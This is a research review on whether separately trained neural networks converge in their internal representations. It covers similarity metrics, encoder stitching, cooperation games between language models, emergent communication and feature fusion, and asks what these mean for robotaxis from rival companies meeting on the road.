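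To test this, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by nearest-neighbour overlap and grouped them by how many tasks each could solve in a varied benchmark. The most capable models had similar representations, while the weak ones differed from one another. They also used Wikipedia pictures and their captions to compare vision models with language models trained only on text. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours matched those of the vision models. But the scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether the gap is noise or real disagreement.

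Researchers have proposed three reasons why separately trained networks become alike. The first is the number of tasks each network must perform. Many representations are good enough to tell road from pavement, but fewer can also support reading signs, estimating speeds and predicting what a pedestrian will do. The second is size. If one best representation exists, large networks are more likely to get close to it, while small ones reach different approximations. The third is that deep networks tend to learn simple solutions, and there are fewer of these than complicated ones.

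There is also a mathematical argument, for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, its best representation f satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If cyclists and parked vans turn up together three times as often as chance would predict, the first term is log 3, or about 1.1. Now suppose that one network learns from cameras and another from lidar, and that each sensor gives a different reading for every different event. The probabilities are then the same for both sensors, so both networks arrive at the same products for every pair of scenes, and therefore at the same geometry.

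Real sensors don't meet that condition. A camera can tell a red light from a green one, which lidar mostly can't do. On an unlit road, lidar picks out a kerb that a camera may miss. Huh and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that alignment can rise only as far as the information shared by the two inputs allows. They also restrict their argument to systems that do many tasks, because a narrow task leaves room for shortcuts. They suggest that an autonomous vehicle that follows lanes on a highway, for example, might never converge with other systems.

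A city robotaxi has a broader job than the lane-following in Huh and colleagues' example, so the argument from many tasks applies better to it. The argument from size applies less well, because the network must be small enough to run on a computer in the car. The companies' engineers also read the same research and buy similar chips, which Huh and colleagues count as a separate, social reason for AI systems to grow alike.

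### Convergence under closer measurement

Most of the later dispute is about measurement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that bigger networks can score higher without being more alike. Extra width inflates scores, as it did for CKA in the random-noise example. Extra depth also inflates them, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. That gives 144 chances of a lucky match for two 12-layer networks and 2,304 for two 48-layer networks.

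Their correction is to shuffle one network's inputs, so that the rows of the two tables no longer correspond, and to compute the best match again. After many shuffles they have a threshold τ that unrelated networks rarely exceed. The corrected score is

(s − τ) / (s_max − τ)

or zero if the raw score s is below τ. With a raw score of 0.40, a threshold of 0.25 and a maximum of 1, it is 0.2. After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity in larger models largely disappeared for CKA and other measures of overall geometry. It survived for nearest-neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are close to which, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student.

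Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original comparison of pictures with captions used only 1,024 pairs. In a collection that small, two models can share a nearest neighbour just because the collection contains nothing closer. With ten neighbours per item, the overlap between a vision model and a language model was 0.135 on the small collection and 0.008 on one of 15 million. In the larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, and the language model's a caption about the same make of car. The overlap stayed much higher between models that shared a type of input, at 0.35 to 0.62 on the large collections.

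They also tested 55 language models and found that, among the newer ones, those with better scores on reasoning benchmarks were no longer more similar to the vision models.

The latest reply, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), argues that these studies conflict because they apply tests of different strength. Two networks that agree on every distance between items must also agree on every item's nearest neighbours, but they can agree on neighbours and still differ on distances, so a pair can pass a weak test and fail a strong one. The paper attributes at least part of the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found to the fixed number of neighbours. An item's ten nearest neighbours are far closer to it among 15 million items than among a thousand, so networks must agree on much finer distinctions to match in the larger collection. When the number of neighbours grew in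 proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed roughly stable, as Koepke and colleagues had also found.

Shi and colleagues also question the correction. In one family of language models, it turned a clear upward trend in CKA into a clear downward one, and they could predict the drop from the features of single models, without comparing any two. When they compared a fixed layer instead of the best-matching one, the correction did not reverse the trend. So it remains open whether overall geometry is converging. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so different results from the two may not reflect a difference between local and global structure.

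For two cars, coarse agreement would mean that both networks group cyclists with cyclists and vans with vans. That would prevent some conflicts, but distinguishing a cyclist who is about to swing out from one who will ride straight on takes finer agreement. Cameras and lidar record the same street at the same moment, while a caption leaves out nearly everything about where things are. The collapse in alignment between pictures and text therefore probably understates how alike the networks of a Tesla and a Waymo are. The results for pairs of vision models may overstate it. Koepke and colleagues report an RSA score of about 0.82 between vision models from different families, DINOv2 and DINOv3, but both came from Meta.

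### Shared recordings or a shared job

Robotaxi companies don't share their recordings, but they train their networks for nearly the same task. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks under controlled conditions to test how shared data and shared tasks each affect the similarity of their representations.

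In one experiment, two image networks shared anywhere from none to all of their training pictures. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, their similarity, measured by CKA, rose from about 0.45 with no shared pictures to about 0.57 when all were shared. Most of the similarity was therefore present without any overlap, presumably because both sets came from the same collection.

In another experiment, both networks were trained on the same pictures, each showing a coloured shape and a digit, and only the labels differed. When one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit, CKA was near zero, based on a line fitted to the results. When both learned to name the shape, digit and colour, it was about 0.65. Training on the same pictures did little to make the networks alike if they had learned to use different features.

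If the same holds for driving, how companies define their categories could matter more than whose cars recorded the street. One company might train its network to separate people on electric scooters from people on foot, while another might group them together. This extrapolates from small networks that shared a design, and the pattern had exceptions. On CIFAR-100, for example, similarity on ordinary test pictures fell slightly when the data and the tasks both overlapped more.

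Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, give the task a smaller role in explaining alignment. They tracked pairs of image networks through training and found that nearly all of the eventual alignment appeared during the first pass through the training pictures, well before accuracy peaked. They conclude that the networks' design and the general statistics of the pictures account for most of the alignment. But all the networks they compared in this way had the same task, so they did not test what happens when tasks differ. The first pass through the training set, ImageNet, also covers more than a million pictures, enough to learn a good deal about the task, and they did not establish when during that pass the alignment arose.

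### Unfamiliar images

In the same study, Kapoor and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same design and training pictures, differing only in their random starting points and the order of training. They measured alignment as the correlation between the two networks' activations after a Procrustes rotation. On ordinary photographs, alignment was highest in the early layers and fell with depth, but stayed above 0.5.

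Next they used 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, inverted colours, low contrast and added noise. The early layers stayed about as well aligned as before, but the deeper layers diverged more as the pictures became stranger. Alignment in the deeper layers was high on the sets that the networks could still classify and low on the sets that they could not. Networks trained without labels showed the same split between early and deep layers.

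Kapoor and colleagues suggest that early layers respond to edges and textures, which almost any picture contains, while deeper layers combine these features in ways suited to the training task. Training pushes two networks towards similar combinations for familiar pictures but not for pictures unlike any they have seen, where chance differences in training can determine how each network combines the features.

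A driving policy bases its actions on the deeper layers. Two companies' networks could therefore represent scenes similarly over thousands of kilometres of ordinary streets but differ at an overturned lorry or a police officer directing traffic by torchlight. If 10 scenes in a probe set of 1,000 are strange, only 9,945 of the 499,500 distances that RSA compares involve a strange scene, or about 2%. The networks could disagree completely about those ten scenes and still get a high overall similarity score.

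Divergence would make conflicts at a gap more likely, and it may not make two cars less likely to miss the same pedestrian. The image networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested tended to go wrong on the same line drawings and silhouettes. The two studies used different networks and measures, but together they suggest that deep layers can diverge without the errors becoming independent.

This may not apply to cars, for two reasons. First, for the altered pictures, Kapoor and colleagues compared only networks of the same design, and networks from rival companies differ in much more than their starting points. Second, noise and low contrast resemble fog and glare more than they resemble an unusual event that the camera records clearly, such as a horse on a motorway.

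### Seven networks on a small track

In an early study, *A Systematic Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Teti, Hahn and colleagues (2018) compared only the behaviour of driving networks. They trained seven types of network on about 250,000 video frames of people steering a small remote-controlled vehicle around an L-shaped foam track. Each network then drove 40 laps with each type of image input while a ceiling camera recorded the vehicle's path.

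All seven networks learned from the same human drivers, but each network's paths were more like one another than like any other network's. Four of the better networks took fairly similar paths. ResNet-26 took very different ones but still completed laps about as often as most of the others.

Performance on recorded data did not reliably predict driving performance. Inception-V3 and VGG-16 predicted the human drivers' choices equally well, but when both received several frames at a time, Inception-V3 completed 50% of its laps and VGG-16 completed 95%. When the researchers changed the shape of the track, rearranged the room and added obstacles, every network completed far fewer laps. The best network's completion rate fell from 100% to 55%, and ResNet-26 finished only a quarter of its laps. The researchers did not film these runs, so it is unknown whether the networks' paths also grew further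 apart. Because the vehicle moved at a constant speed and met no traffic, the experiment compared steering habits more than overall driving.

### Two encoders with the same planner

*From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* compares the internal representations of a vision-language model and a vision-only network. The researchers trained the two driving systems on the same data, with planners of the same design and images from a single front camera. In the main comparison, CKA between the two was about 0.22 at the encoders and 0.54 just before the choice of action. The share of matched patterns with canonical correlations above 0.8 also rose, from 5 of 28 pairs at the encoders to 28 of 78 just before the action.

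The researchers also trained a third network to split each system's features into a part that both shared and a part unique to each. They then tried to reconstruct each system's features from the other's shared part. Just before the action, the vision-language system's shared part accounted for 76% of the variation in the vision-only system's features, while the vision-only system's shared part accounted for only 55% of the variation in the vision-language system's. Using a system's own shared part instead raised these figures by just 6 or 7 percentage points, so most of the shortfall came from what the shared parts left out rather than from swapping them.

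The researchers trained new policies on different parts of the features and scored them out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort. The parts left out affected the driving.

| Features available to the policy | Score | High scores in 187 complex scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part only | 83.0 | 33 |
| Shared part and vision-only features | 86.1 | 37 |
| Shared part and vision-language features | 86.9 | 86 |
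| All of these | 87.5 | 99 |

In most scenes the two original systems scored about the same. The researchers picked out 279 in which one planned a nearly perfect path and the other a nearly worthless one. The vision-only system did better in 55 of the 92 that involved simple lane-keeping. The vision-language system did better in 139 of the other 187, which included junctions, roadworks and unclear road edges. It also did better in all 12 scenes with dense clutter or hidden objects. This fits the findings of Kapoor and colleagues, in that the systems differed most in unusual scenes. But here the systems also had different designs, which could also explain why their results differed.

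The most worrying result for anyone hoping to predict conflicts from activations is that the two systems' features barely helped predict which system would plan the better path. The researchers trained several kinds of classifier on those features to make this prediction. Always choosing correctly would have raised the average score from 90.80, for the vision-language system alone, to 93.58. The best classifier reached 90.96, about 6% of the possible gain. A network that scored the two proposed paths reached 91.75, about a third of the gain. Comparing the intended paths of two companies' cars may be more useful than comparing their features for finding scenes where the cars would act differently.

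### A new encoder for an old policy

Similar geometry does not make features interchangeable, as the flipped-sign example showed. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, measured how this affects driving. They studied maintenance within one company, where engineers often retrain a car's perception network, but retraining and revalidating its policy is expensive. They froze a policy, replaced the encoder, and tested the car in a simulator, where it had to turn right at a junction without signals and merge into dense traffic. The driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other faults.

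| What changed in the encoder | No repair | Linear stitching | Convolutional stitching | Policy retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting point | 34.91 | 96.00 | 98.51 | 99.12 |
| Number and position of sensors | 15.31 | 43.79 | 91.19 | 97.56 |
| Real training data instead of simulated | 34.76 | 35.63 | 89.88 | 35.10 |

The car scored 98.58 with its original encoder. Replacing that encoder with one trained with the same design, sensors and data, but from a different random starting point, ruined its driving. Adding a linear layer fitted to 2,048 pairs of features restored nearly all of the lost performance. The two encoders had learned similar representations of the streets, which differed mainly by a linear transformation.

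Larger changes needed the more flexible convolutional layer, which applies the same small transformation at every position on the network's internal map of the street. It has only about a thousand main weights, too few to learn to drive, but the researchers trained it with labelled scenes from the simulator, so it may have corrected some errors in perception as well as translating between formats. That would help to explain the last row. The encoder there was trained on real streets and worked poorly in the simulator, so retraining the whole policy did almost nothing. In the test with different sensors, fitting the convolutional layer took 0.91 hours and retraining the policy took 22.18 hours.

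One of their tests comes close to comparing a Tesla with a Waymo. The researchers connected a camera-only encoder, and then a lidar-only one, to the later part of a network trained on both sensors, and used each combination to draw a map of the street from above. The score is the average overlap between the areas drawn and the true areas, from 0 to 1. The original network scored 0.593. Connected directly, the two encoders each scored about 0.19. Connected through a linear layer, the camera encoder scored 0.515 and the lidar encoder 0.526. So each sensor alone supplied most of the information needed for the map, and a linear layer was enough to make it usable by the other network. The researchers did not report driving scores for this test.

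Li, Xiao and colleagues also found that CKA between encoders with the same training signal increased in the later layers, whereas Kapoor and colleagues found that alignment fell with depth. These results may not conflict, since the networks and measures differ. One possible reason for the difference is that Li, Xiao and colleagues' driving encoders had to reproduce a detailed map of the street, which constrains the later layers far more than a single label such as "bicycle" does.

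### From research networks to company cars

None of these driving studies used the networks that robotaxi companies run on the street. Each study varied only one or two factors, while rival companies' systems differ in sensors, recordings, encoders and policies at the same time.

Some of the results should still apply to networks from different companies. If changing only the random starting point makes an encoder's features useless to an existing policy, one company's features will almost certainly be useless to another company's policy without translation. Rival cars will probably also differ more in complicated scenes than on open road, since the vision-language and vision-only systems did so even with the same camera and training data.

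The similarity scores carry over less well to the companies' networks. A CKA of 0.54 came from two systems with matching planners and identical images, which suggests that networks from rival companies would score lower. But the companies train on far more driving, and if Huh and colleagues are right, more data and more tasks should raise the score. We can't tell from the research networks which effect is stronger.

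These results also can't show how often two companies' cars would conflict, because each system planned its path without the other on the road. In the 279 scenes with the widest gaps in score, one system drove well and the other badly, but their actions would not necessarily have conflicted.

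## Whether models with similar representations cooperate better

A similarity score for two driving networks would be much more useful if it predicted how well the cars cooperate when they meet. Researchers have tested a similar idea with language models, which are easier to pair up in large numbers than driving networks.

In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Yujin Potter and colleagues studied 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. The models came from eight families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They form 276 pairs, including 253 pairs of different models and 23 of a model with itself.

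Based on research on people, Potter and colleagues expected models with similar representations to cooperate better and to produce less novel output. Brain scans had shown that similar responses to the same videos predict who becomes friends, and other studies had linked new ideas to groups whose members differ.

The researchers measured similarity separately from the games. They gave every model the same four probe sets of text: 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, two collections of maths problems, and a set of questions that test truthfulness. For each set, they computed CKA, the 0-to-1 score for shared geometry, from the models' activations at the end of each text.

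### Four games of cooperation

In the word-guessing game, one model picks a secret word for each letter of the alphabet and gives a one-word hint. The other model sees the letter and the hint and guesses once. The score is the number of correct guesses out of 26. In one round, for the letter M, a Falcon model picked "moon" and gave the hint "night", and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b guessed "midnight". "Midnight" fits the hint as well as "moon" does, so the two models failed to coordinate even though neither made a factual mistake. When gpt-oss-20b played with a copy of itself, one copy picked "mystery" and gave the hint "puzzle", and the other guessed "mystery".

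Each model starts the public good game with $100. In each of five rounds, both models decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot, which grows by 30% and is then split equally. Each model gets back 65 cents for every dollar either one puts in. A model therefore does better in any one round by paying nothing, but both do better if both pay than if neither does. Each finishes with $371 if both always pay in everything, compared with $100 if neither ever pays.

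In divide-a-dollar, two models each demand a share of a dollar. If the demands add up to a dollar or less, each model gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. Over five rounds, two models that always split the dollar equally earn $2.50 each.

The last game is a version of the Keynesian beauty contest. Both models choose a number from 0 to 100 and try to get close to two-thirds of the average. The score for each round is 100 minus the distance from that target. The best reply to any number is half of it, so two models that each reason about the other's reasoning end up at 0 and score the full 500 over five rounds. Two models that both choose 50 every time score 417.

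In the three games with five rounds, each model reads its partner's choice and the reasoning behind it after every round.

### More similar pairs scored higher

Some models play well with any partner, and each model appears in many pairs, so a simple correlation between similarity and score would be misleading. Potter and colleagues instead fitted a mixed-effects regression:

score = α + β · CKA + uᵢ + vⱼ + error

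Here uᵢ and vⱼ are adjustments for the two models in the pair, which absorb each model's general tendency to score high or low. The slope β is the change in score that goes with a rise in CKA from 0 to 1, given who is playing. With the Wikipedia probe set, the observed CKA scores ran from 0.106 to 0.92, and the fitted lines give these predictions for the two ends of that range:

| Game | If both cooperate fully | Least similar pair | Most similar pair | Change |
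|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | 26 words | 9.0 | 14.8 | 66% |
| Public good | $371 | $154 | $197 | 27% |
| Divide-a-dollar | $2.50 | $1.52 | $1.87 | 24% |
| Beauty contest | 500 points | 421 | 436 | 4% |

The gain in word guessing is about six words (95% confidence interval roughly four to seven). The effect in the beauty contest is weak, partly because the best strategy hardly depends on the partner. One model, gpt-oss-20b, chose 0 whatever its partner did.

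The slopes were positive and statistically significant in every game with every probe set. They remained so when the researchers used a corrected version of CKA or matched each layer with its best counterpart. The size of the effect was less consistent. In divide-a-dollar, the slope was nearly twice as steep with the Wikipedia passages as with the other three probe sets, although the confidence intervals overlap.

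### Similar partners add fewer new ideas

The same pairs also did four creative tasks. They wrote a story about a girl and her dog, a biography of an imaginary historical figure, and a haiku about a whale and a walnut tree, and they named the best thing about going on vacation. Each model first brainstormed alone, then read both sets of ideas and wrote its own final version. Each pair did every task ten times, and a separate model counted how many of the ten results were distinct.

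From the least to the most similar pair, the predicted number of distinct results fell by 2.8 for the haiku, 1.0 for the biography and 0.8 for the vacation question. It fell by 0.25 for the story, which could easily be chance. Another model's ratings of the quality of the results showed no clear trend.

Potter and colleagues also compared what a model wrote from its own ideas alone with what it wrote after reading its partner's ideas. They measured how much better a reference language model predicted the joint version when it was given the solo version. In all four tasks, the improvement was larger when the partners were more similar.

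This may be because a partner that tends to produce the same ideas has little to add. In one of their examples, a Falcon model and a Phi model, made by different companies, each brainstormed the story alone. Both named the girl Emily and the dog Max, and both had her discover an old map that led to treasure.

### Behaviour, ability and family

Similar representations might predict cooperation only because similar models make similar choices. To check this, Potter and colleagues extended the regression to include the gap between the two models' numbers, such as the difference between their payments into the pot. In the public good game and divide-a-dollar, representational similarity still predicted the score, and the gap did not. In the beauty contest, the reverse was true. But the gap is a narrow measure of behaviour, because it is zero both when the two models pay in everything and when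 they pay nothing.

This control is the most interesting one for comparing cars, because if the gap in behaviour had fully explained the outcomes, there would be no reason to look inside the networks. In two of the three games where the researchers could check, the networks' activations carried information about the outcome that this measure of behaviour missed.

A strong model paired with a weak one might also do badly because of the gap in ability, whatever their representations. The researchers controlled for the difference between the models' scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The effects in word guessing, the public good game and divide-a-dollar hardly changed. The beauty contest effect shrank by more than a quarter and was no longer statistically significant. The drop in distinct biographies also lost significance. The researchers describe their results as robust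 to this control, which is accurate for three of the four cooperation games. In a rerun with less randomness in the models' answers, the beauty contest effect persisted with the same control.

Another regression included whether the two models were identical, whether they belonged to the same family, whether they shared a tokenizer (the program that splits text into the pieces a model reads), and how much they differed in size. Similarity remained the strongest predictor of both cooperation and novelty. In the less random rerun, moving from the least to the most similar pair was associated with a rise in cooperation of about a third of a standard deviation, and the largest difference in size with a fall of about a fifth. Effects of this magnitude are noticeable across hundreds of pairs but would be a poor guide to how any particular pair cooperates.

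### Do early layers matter most?

Potter and colleagues then split each model's layers into early, middle and late thirds and ran the regressions separately for each. The slopes were steepest for the early layers in all four cooperation games. In word guessing, they were 10.5 for the early layers, 4.5 for the middle and 3.5 for the late. The researchers suggest that a shared basic understanding of words matters most.

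This conclusion is less secure than it looks, because each slope gives the change in score for a full point of CKA. If CKA varies less across pairs in the early layers than in the late ones, the early slope can be steeper even when the difference in cooperation is the same. The uncertainty in the slopes suggests this, since the interval is also widest for the early layers. Dividing each word-guessing slope by its standard error gives 7.8 for the early layers, 7.9 for the middle and 7.6 for the late, so the evidence for an effect is about equally strong at every depth. One of the creative tasks was also an exception, as the late layers best predicted how many distinct biographies a pair would write.

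### Why the result may not apply to cars

The regressions in this study show that similar pairs cooperate better. Potter and colleagues did not experimentally vary how similar the models were, however, so something else could produce both the similarity and the cooperation. Shared training text is the obvious candidate. Two models that learned from the same web pages would probably have similar activations and would also link "puzzle" with "mystery". They had no measure of how much training data their models shared, but they suggest that representational similarity is useful partly because it reflects hidden factors of this kind.

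A regulator could use a similarity score to predict which companies' cars are likely to clash, even if the real cause of cooperation is shared training data. But a company that wants fewer clashes needs to know whether making its network more like a rival's would help, and a correlation between similarity and cooperation can't show that.

The games also leave out the main difficulty in traffic. Both models read the same rules in the same words, and each reads exactly what the other chose and why. Two cars have different sensors and viewpoints, may meet only once, and learn about each other mostly from each other's movements.

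The payoffs differ as well. In divide-a-dollar, two identical models can easily cooperate by both asking for half, whereas two cars at a gap need to do different things. Similarity can still hurt in divide-a-dollar, since two copies of a model that always asks for 60 cents would never get anything. The two players in word guessing do have different roles, but the rules assign them.

Potter and colleagues expect the link between similar representations and cooperation to depend on the setting. They cite studies of people and game theory research in which diversity helped cooperation, and they call for work on when the link disappears or reverses.

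### Agents that learn to talk about pictures

Experiments with smaller networks give better evidence about cause and effect, because researchers can train both partners from the start. Many use a referential game, which descends from the signalling games in David Lewis's work on convention. One network, the speaker, sees a target picture and sends a message to a second network, the listener, which has to pick the target from several pictures. The symbols in the messages mean nothing at first, and the networks develop a code by trial and error.

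In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) examined the internal representations of two networks, a speaker and a listener. Both saw the same two photographs of different kinds of object, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The speaker sent one of 100 symbols, and both networks earned a reward if the listener chose the right photograph. Both received the activations of an existing image network that had learned to recognise objects, rather than raw pixels, and each converted the activations into its own representation.

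The researchers expected the speaker's and listener's representations to become more similar to each other while staying close to the input, because the input already separated categories such as beavers and bayonets. They measured similarity with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the distances that two systems put between the same pictures. In the 96 of 100 training runs that succeeded, the speaker and listener ended with an RSA score of 0.98 with each other, but only 0.33 with the input. In the four runs that failed, their score with each other was only 0.39, while their scores with the input were higher than in the successful runs, at 0.58 for the speaker and 0.42 for the listener.

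For some pairs of pictures, the drift was large. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input, but −0.27 in the speaker's representation and −0.59 in the listener's. Pictures of a cabin in a field and a telephone, which had almost nothing in common in the input, had a similarity of about 0.95 in both representations.

### How agreement can drift from the picture

The reward explains most of this. It depends only on whether the listener picks the right photograph, so the networks aren't rewarded for keeping avocados together. They can use any quantity that differs between the two pictures, even one with no meaning to a person. The speaker might send one symbol if the target has more of that quantity and another if it has less. For the code to work, the listener has to compute the same quantity, so training pushes its representation towards the speaker's. *The emergence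 of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) compares such codes to hashes, short strings that computers calculate from files to tell them apart without describing their contents.

Bouchacourt and Baroni tested this by replacing the photographs with random noise. The listener still picked the right image 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they swapped which image in a pair was the target, the speaker's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases, as one would expect if the speaker was comparing the two images rather than naming what was in either.

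In another version, the listener saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object, so a code based on accidental details should fail. This version was much harder to learn, and only 19 of 100 runs succeeded. The drift was slightly smaller, with an RSA score of 0.90 between the networks and about 0.4 with the input, but the best pair still succeeded on 87% of noise images.

These networks nearly always chose the right photograph, which was all the game required, so their drift doesn't show that they had false beliefs about the photographs. However, a pair trained on identical photographs scored 100% on that game but 72% when the listener saw different photographs of the same objects. Drift was also measured relative to one particular image network, so a low score with the input means that the networks no longer grouped pictures as that network did.

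Rival companies' cars don't learn together, so they are unlikely to develop such a private code with one another. The risk is more realistic within a company. Cars that learn to drive in simulation by playing against copies of themselves, as the teacher network in *TerraTransfer* did, could settle who goes first at a gap by a rule that works only between copies, such as giving way to the car nearer to a lamp post. They would pass each other smoothly in every test with copies, but the rule wouldn't work with a human driver or another company's car.

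### Tying the agents to the images

Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, repeated the experiment with newer image networks and tried to prevent the drift. Their speaker sent messages about everyday photographs, using up to two symbols from a vocabulary of 40. The drift appeared with all three image networks and every combination of vocabulary size and message length they tried.

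They then added a penalty to the training objective:

(1 − RSA between speaker and listener) + (1 − RSA between speaker and input) + (1 − RSA between listener and input)

The last two terms are essential, because the networks could satisfy the first one by drifting together.

The penalty stopped the drift. All three RSA scores stayed high, and similar pictures now tended to get similar messages. But the networks communicated only about as well as before, both on ordinary photographs and on a harder set of paired pictures that showed the same elements in different relations, such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree. They also still communicated about noise with above-chance success.

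Kouwenhoven and colleagues explain that the penalty acts only on the representations. A separate part of the objective trains communication, and it still rewards any code that works. A representation can therefore preserve what a picture shows while the messages rely on something else. A driving network could have the same problem if its encoder recorded that a cyclist was glancing over a shoulder but its policy didn't use that information.

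The experiment deliberately changed alignment and then measured coordination, but it doesn't directly test the question about cars. The speaker and listener already agreed closely without the penalty, so their relation to the images changed most. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when two networks that represent things differently become more alike.

### Giving two agents the same bias

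Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games*, came closer to that by choosing in advance what each network would represent as similar. Their pictures showed 64 kinds of simple object, one for each combination of four colours, four sizes and four shapes. The speaker described a target with three symbols, and the listener had to find the same kind of object among three pictures.

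The researchers gave a network a colour bias by changing the labels it learned from. The label for a tiny red cylinder normally puts all its weight on "tiny red cylinder". They left 40% of the weight there and spread the other 60% over the 15 other red objects, so the network learned to represent red things similarly. They used the same method to make networks with a bias for size, for shape and for all three features. The standard network, trained on ordinary labels, already leaned towards colour. The researchers then froze the part of each network that had learned from the labels and let pairs of networks develop a code.

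Two standard networks found the target 95.9% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The table gives the results when one or both networks had a bias, each averaged over 20 runs.

| Bias | Both networks have it | Only the speaker | Only the listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 92.9% | 92.2% | 94.7% |
| Size | 91.4% | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| Shape | 93.9% | 94.7% | 96.6% |
| All three features | 96.8% | 95.4% | 96.1% |

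The matched pairs did better only in the last row, where both networks are sensitive to everything the game requires, so matching representations alone do not ensure better cooperation. Two size-focused networks did worse than a standard speaker with a size-focused listener, although the mixed pair represented the objects quite differently. The mixed pair's messages also carried more information about the three features on average, 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 for the matched pair. This is probably because a speaker inclined towards colour and a listener inclined towards size together cover more of the object's features.

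In a further test, Ohmer and colleagues gave each network a bias for two of the three features and made one feature irrelevant to the game. Pairs did best when both networks were biased toward the two relevant features. They did particularly badly when both had the same unsuitable bias, because neither tended to communicate the relevant feature that their bias left out. Two cars that both ignored which side of the street was obstructed would have a similar problem, even with a high similarity score.

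The researchers also let the visual part of the networks change during the game. The partners' representations moved closer together, as in the earlier experiments, but this time they continued to reflect the objects' features. The standard network became better at representing colour, size and shape together, and its average RSA score against the true features rose from 0.44 to more than 0.5. Unlike the networks in the earlier experiments, these kept training on object recognition during the game. When the researchers removed that second task, the game no longer improved the representations overall. A driving network also has many tasks besides getting past other cars, which should help its representations continue to reflect what is on the street.

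These networks were small and their inputs were simple shapes, yet even the worst pairs in the table succeeded more than nine times out of ten. The paired networks also had a long time to adapt their code to each other's biases, which rival companies' cars do not have. Differences in representation could therefore do more harm on the road than they did here. A closer test would keep two companies' driving policies fixed in simulation, train one car's encoder to resemble the other's to varying degrees, and count how often the cars blocked each other at a gap. It would also need to count each car's perception errors, because an encoder can become more like a rival's by copying its mistakes.

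## Exchanging internal features between different vehicles

Two cars that exchange no messages may get past each other even if their networks represent the street differently. Cars that send each other internal features need compatible representations, because the receiving car has to use numbers that another company's encoder produced. Feature exchange is one form of collaborative perception, which can help when, for example, a delivery van hides a cyclist from one driverless car but a second car, coming the other way, has a clear view.

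### Three levels of exchange

The second car could send its raw sensor data (early fusion), a list of the objects it has detected (late fusion), or the features its encoder computes from the data to detect those objects (intermediate fusion). Intermediate fusion is a compromise between the other two. Maleki and Radha (2026) explain in *Faster-HEAL* that raw data can give the best results but needs very high bandwidth, while object lists need little bandwidth but accumulate errors and can contradict one another.

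Features can also preserve evidence that a list would drop. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a cyclist beside the van, and each car catches only a glimpse that multiplies the odds by six. Each car alone then estimates a probability of 40%, so if cars list only objects above 50%, neither lists the cyclist. Combining the two glimpses would give 80%, provided they were independent. Lists could include weak candidates, but that would help only if both companies' confidence scores meant the same thing.

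In most feature-exchange systems, each encoder produces a bird's-eye-view map, a grid over the street with a set of numbers in every cell. The sender transmits this map with its position and heading. The receiver rotates and shifts the map to align it with its own, then fuses the two cell by cell. A detection head, the last part of the network, draws boxes around the objects in the fused map. Much of the early research assumed that both cars ran the same encoder.

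### Different numbers in the same cell

*Bridging the Domain Gap for Multi-Agent Perception* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) identifies three mismatches between feature maps from different encoders. The maps can differ in grid resolution, in how many numbers each cell holds, and in the patterns those numbers follow.

The first two differences can be large. In *CoDS* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one version of PointPillars, a common lidar encoder, divided the street into cells 0.8 metres wide, and another used cells 1.2 metres wide. Both stored 256 numbers per cell, while SECOND, another lidar encoder, stored 512 on the same data.

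Encoders also differ in the patterns of values they produce, which resizing the grid does not fix. Xu and colleagues found that PointPillars produced relatively low values at objects, while a third encoder, VoxelNet, produced high ones. Han and colleagues found relatively high values at objects for PointPillars and low ones for SECOND. The two teams may have drawn their maps differently, but the contrast suggests that even knowing which encoder produced the values may not be enough to interpret them.

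Suppose encoder A gives 0.9 to a cell with an object and 0.1 to an empty one, and encoder B does the reverse. If both detect a cyclist and the receiver averages their maps, every cell comes out at 0.5 and the cyclist is lost. Real fusion modules learn how to weight the maps, but there is no reason to expect a module trained on one encoder's format to work on another's.

Han and colleagues measured the loss on V2V4Real, a set of lidar recordings made by two vehicles on real roads. Their score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects with fewer false alarms. In the table, a detection counts only if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least 70% of the total space the two boxes cover. The receiving car always used PointPillars. The last column shows the result with CoDS, their remedy.

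| Fusion module | Partner also uses PointPillars | Partner uses SECOND, features only resized | Partner uses SECOND, with CoDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 46.2 | 36.6 | 44.2 |
| DiscoNet | 43.3 | 28.8 | 46.5 |
| CoBEVT | 41.6 | 6.5 | 38.6 |

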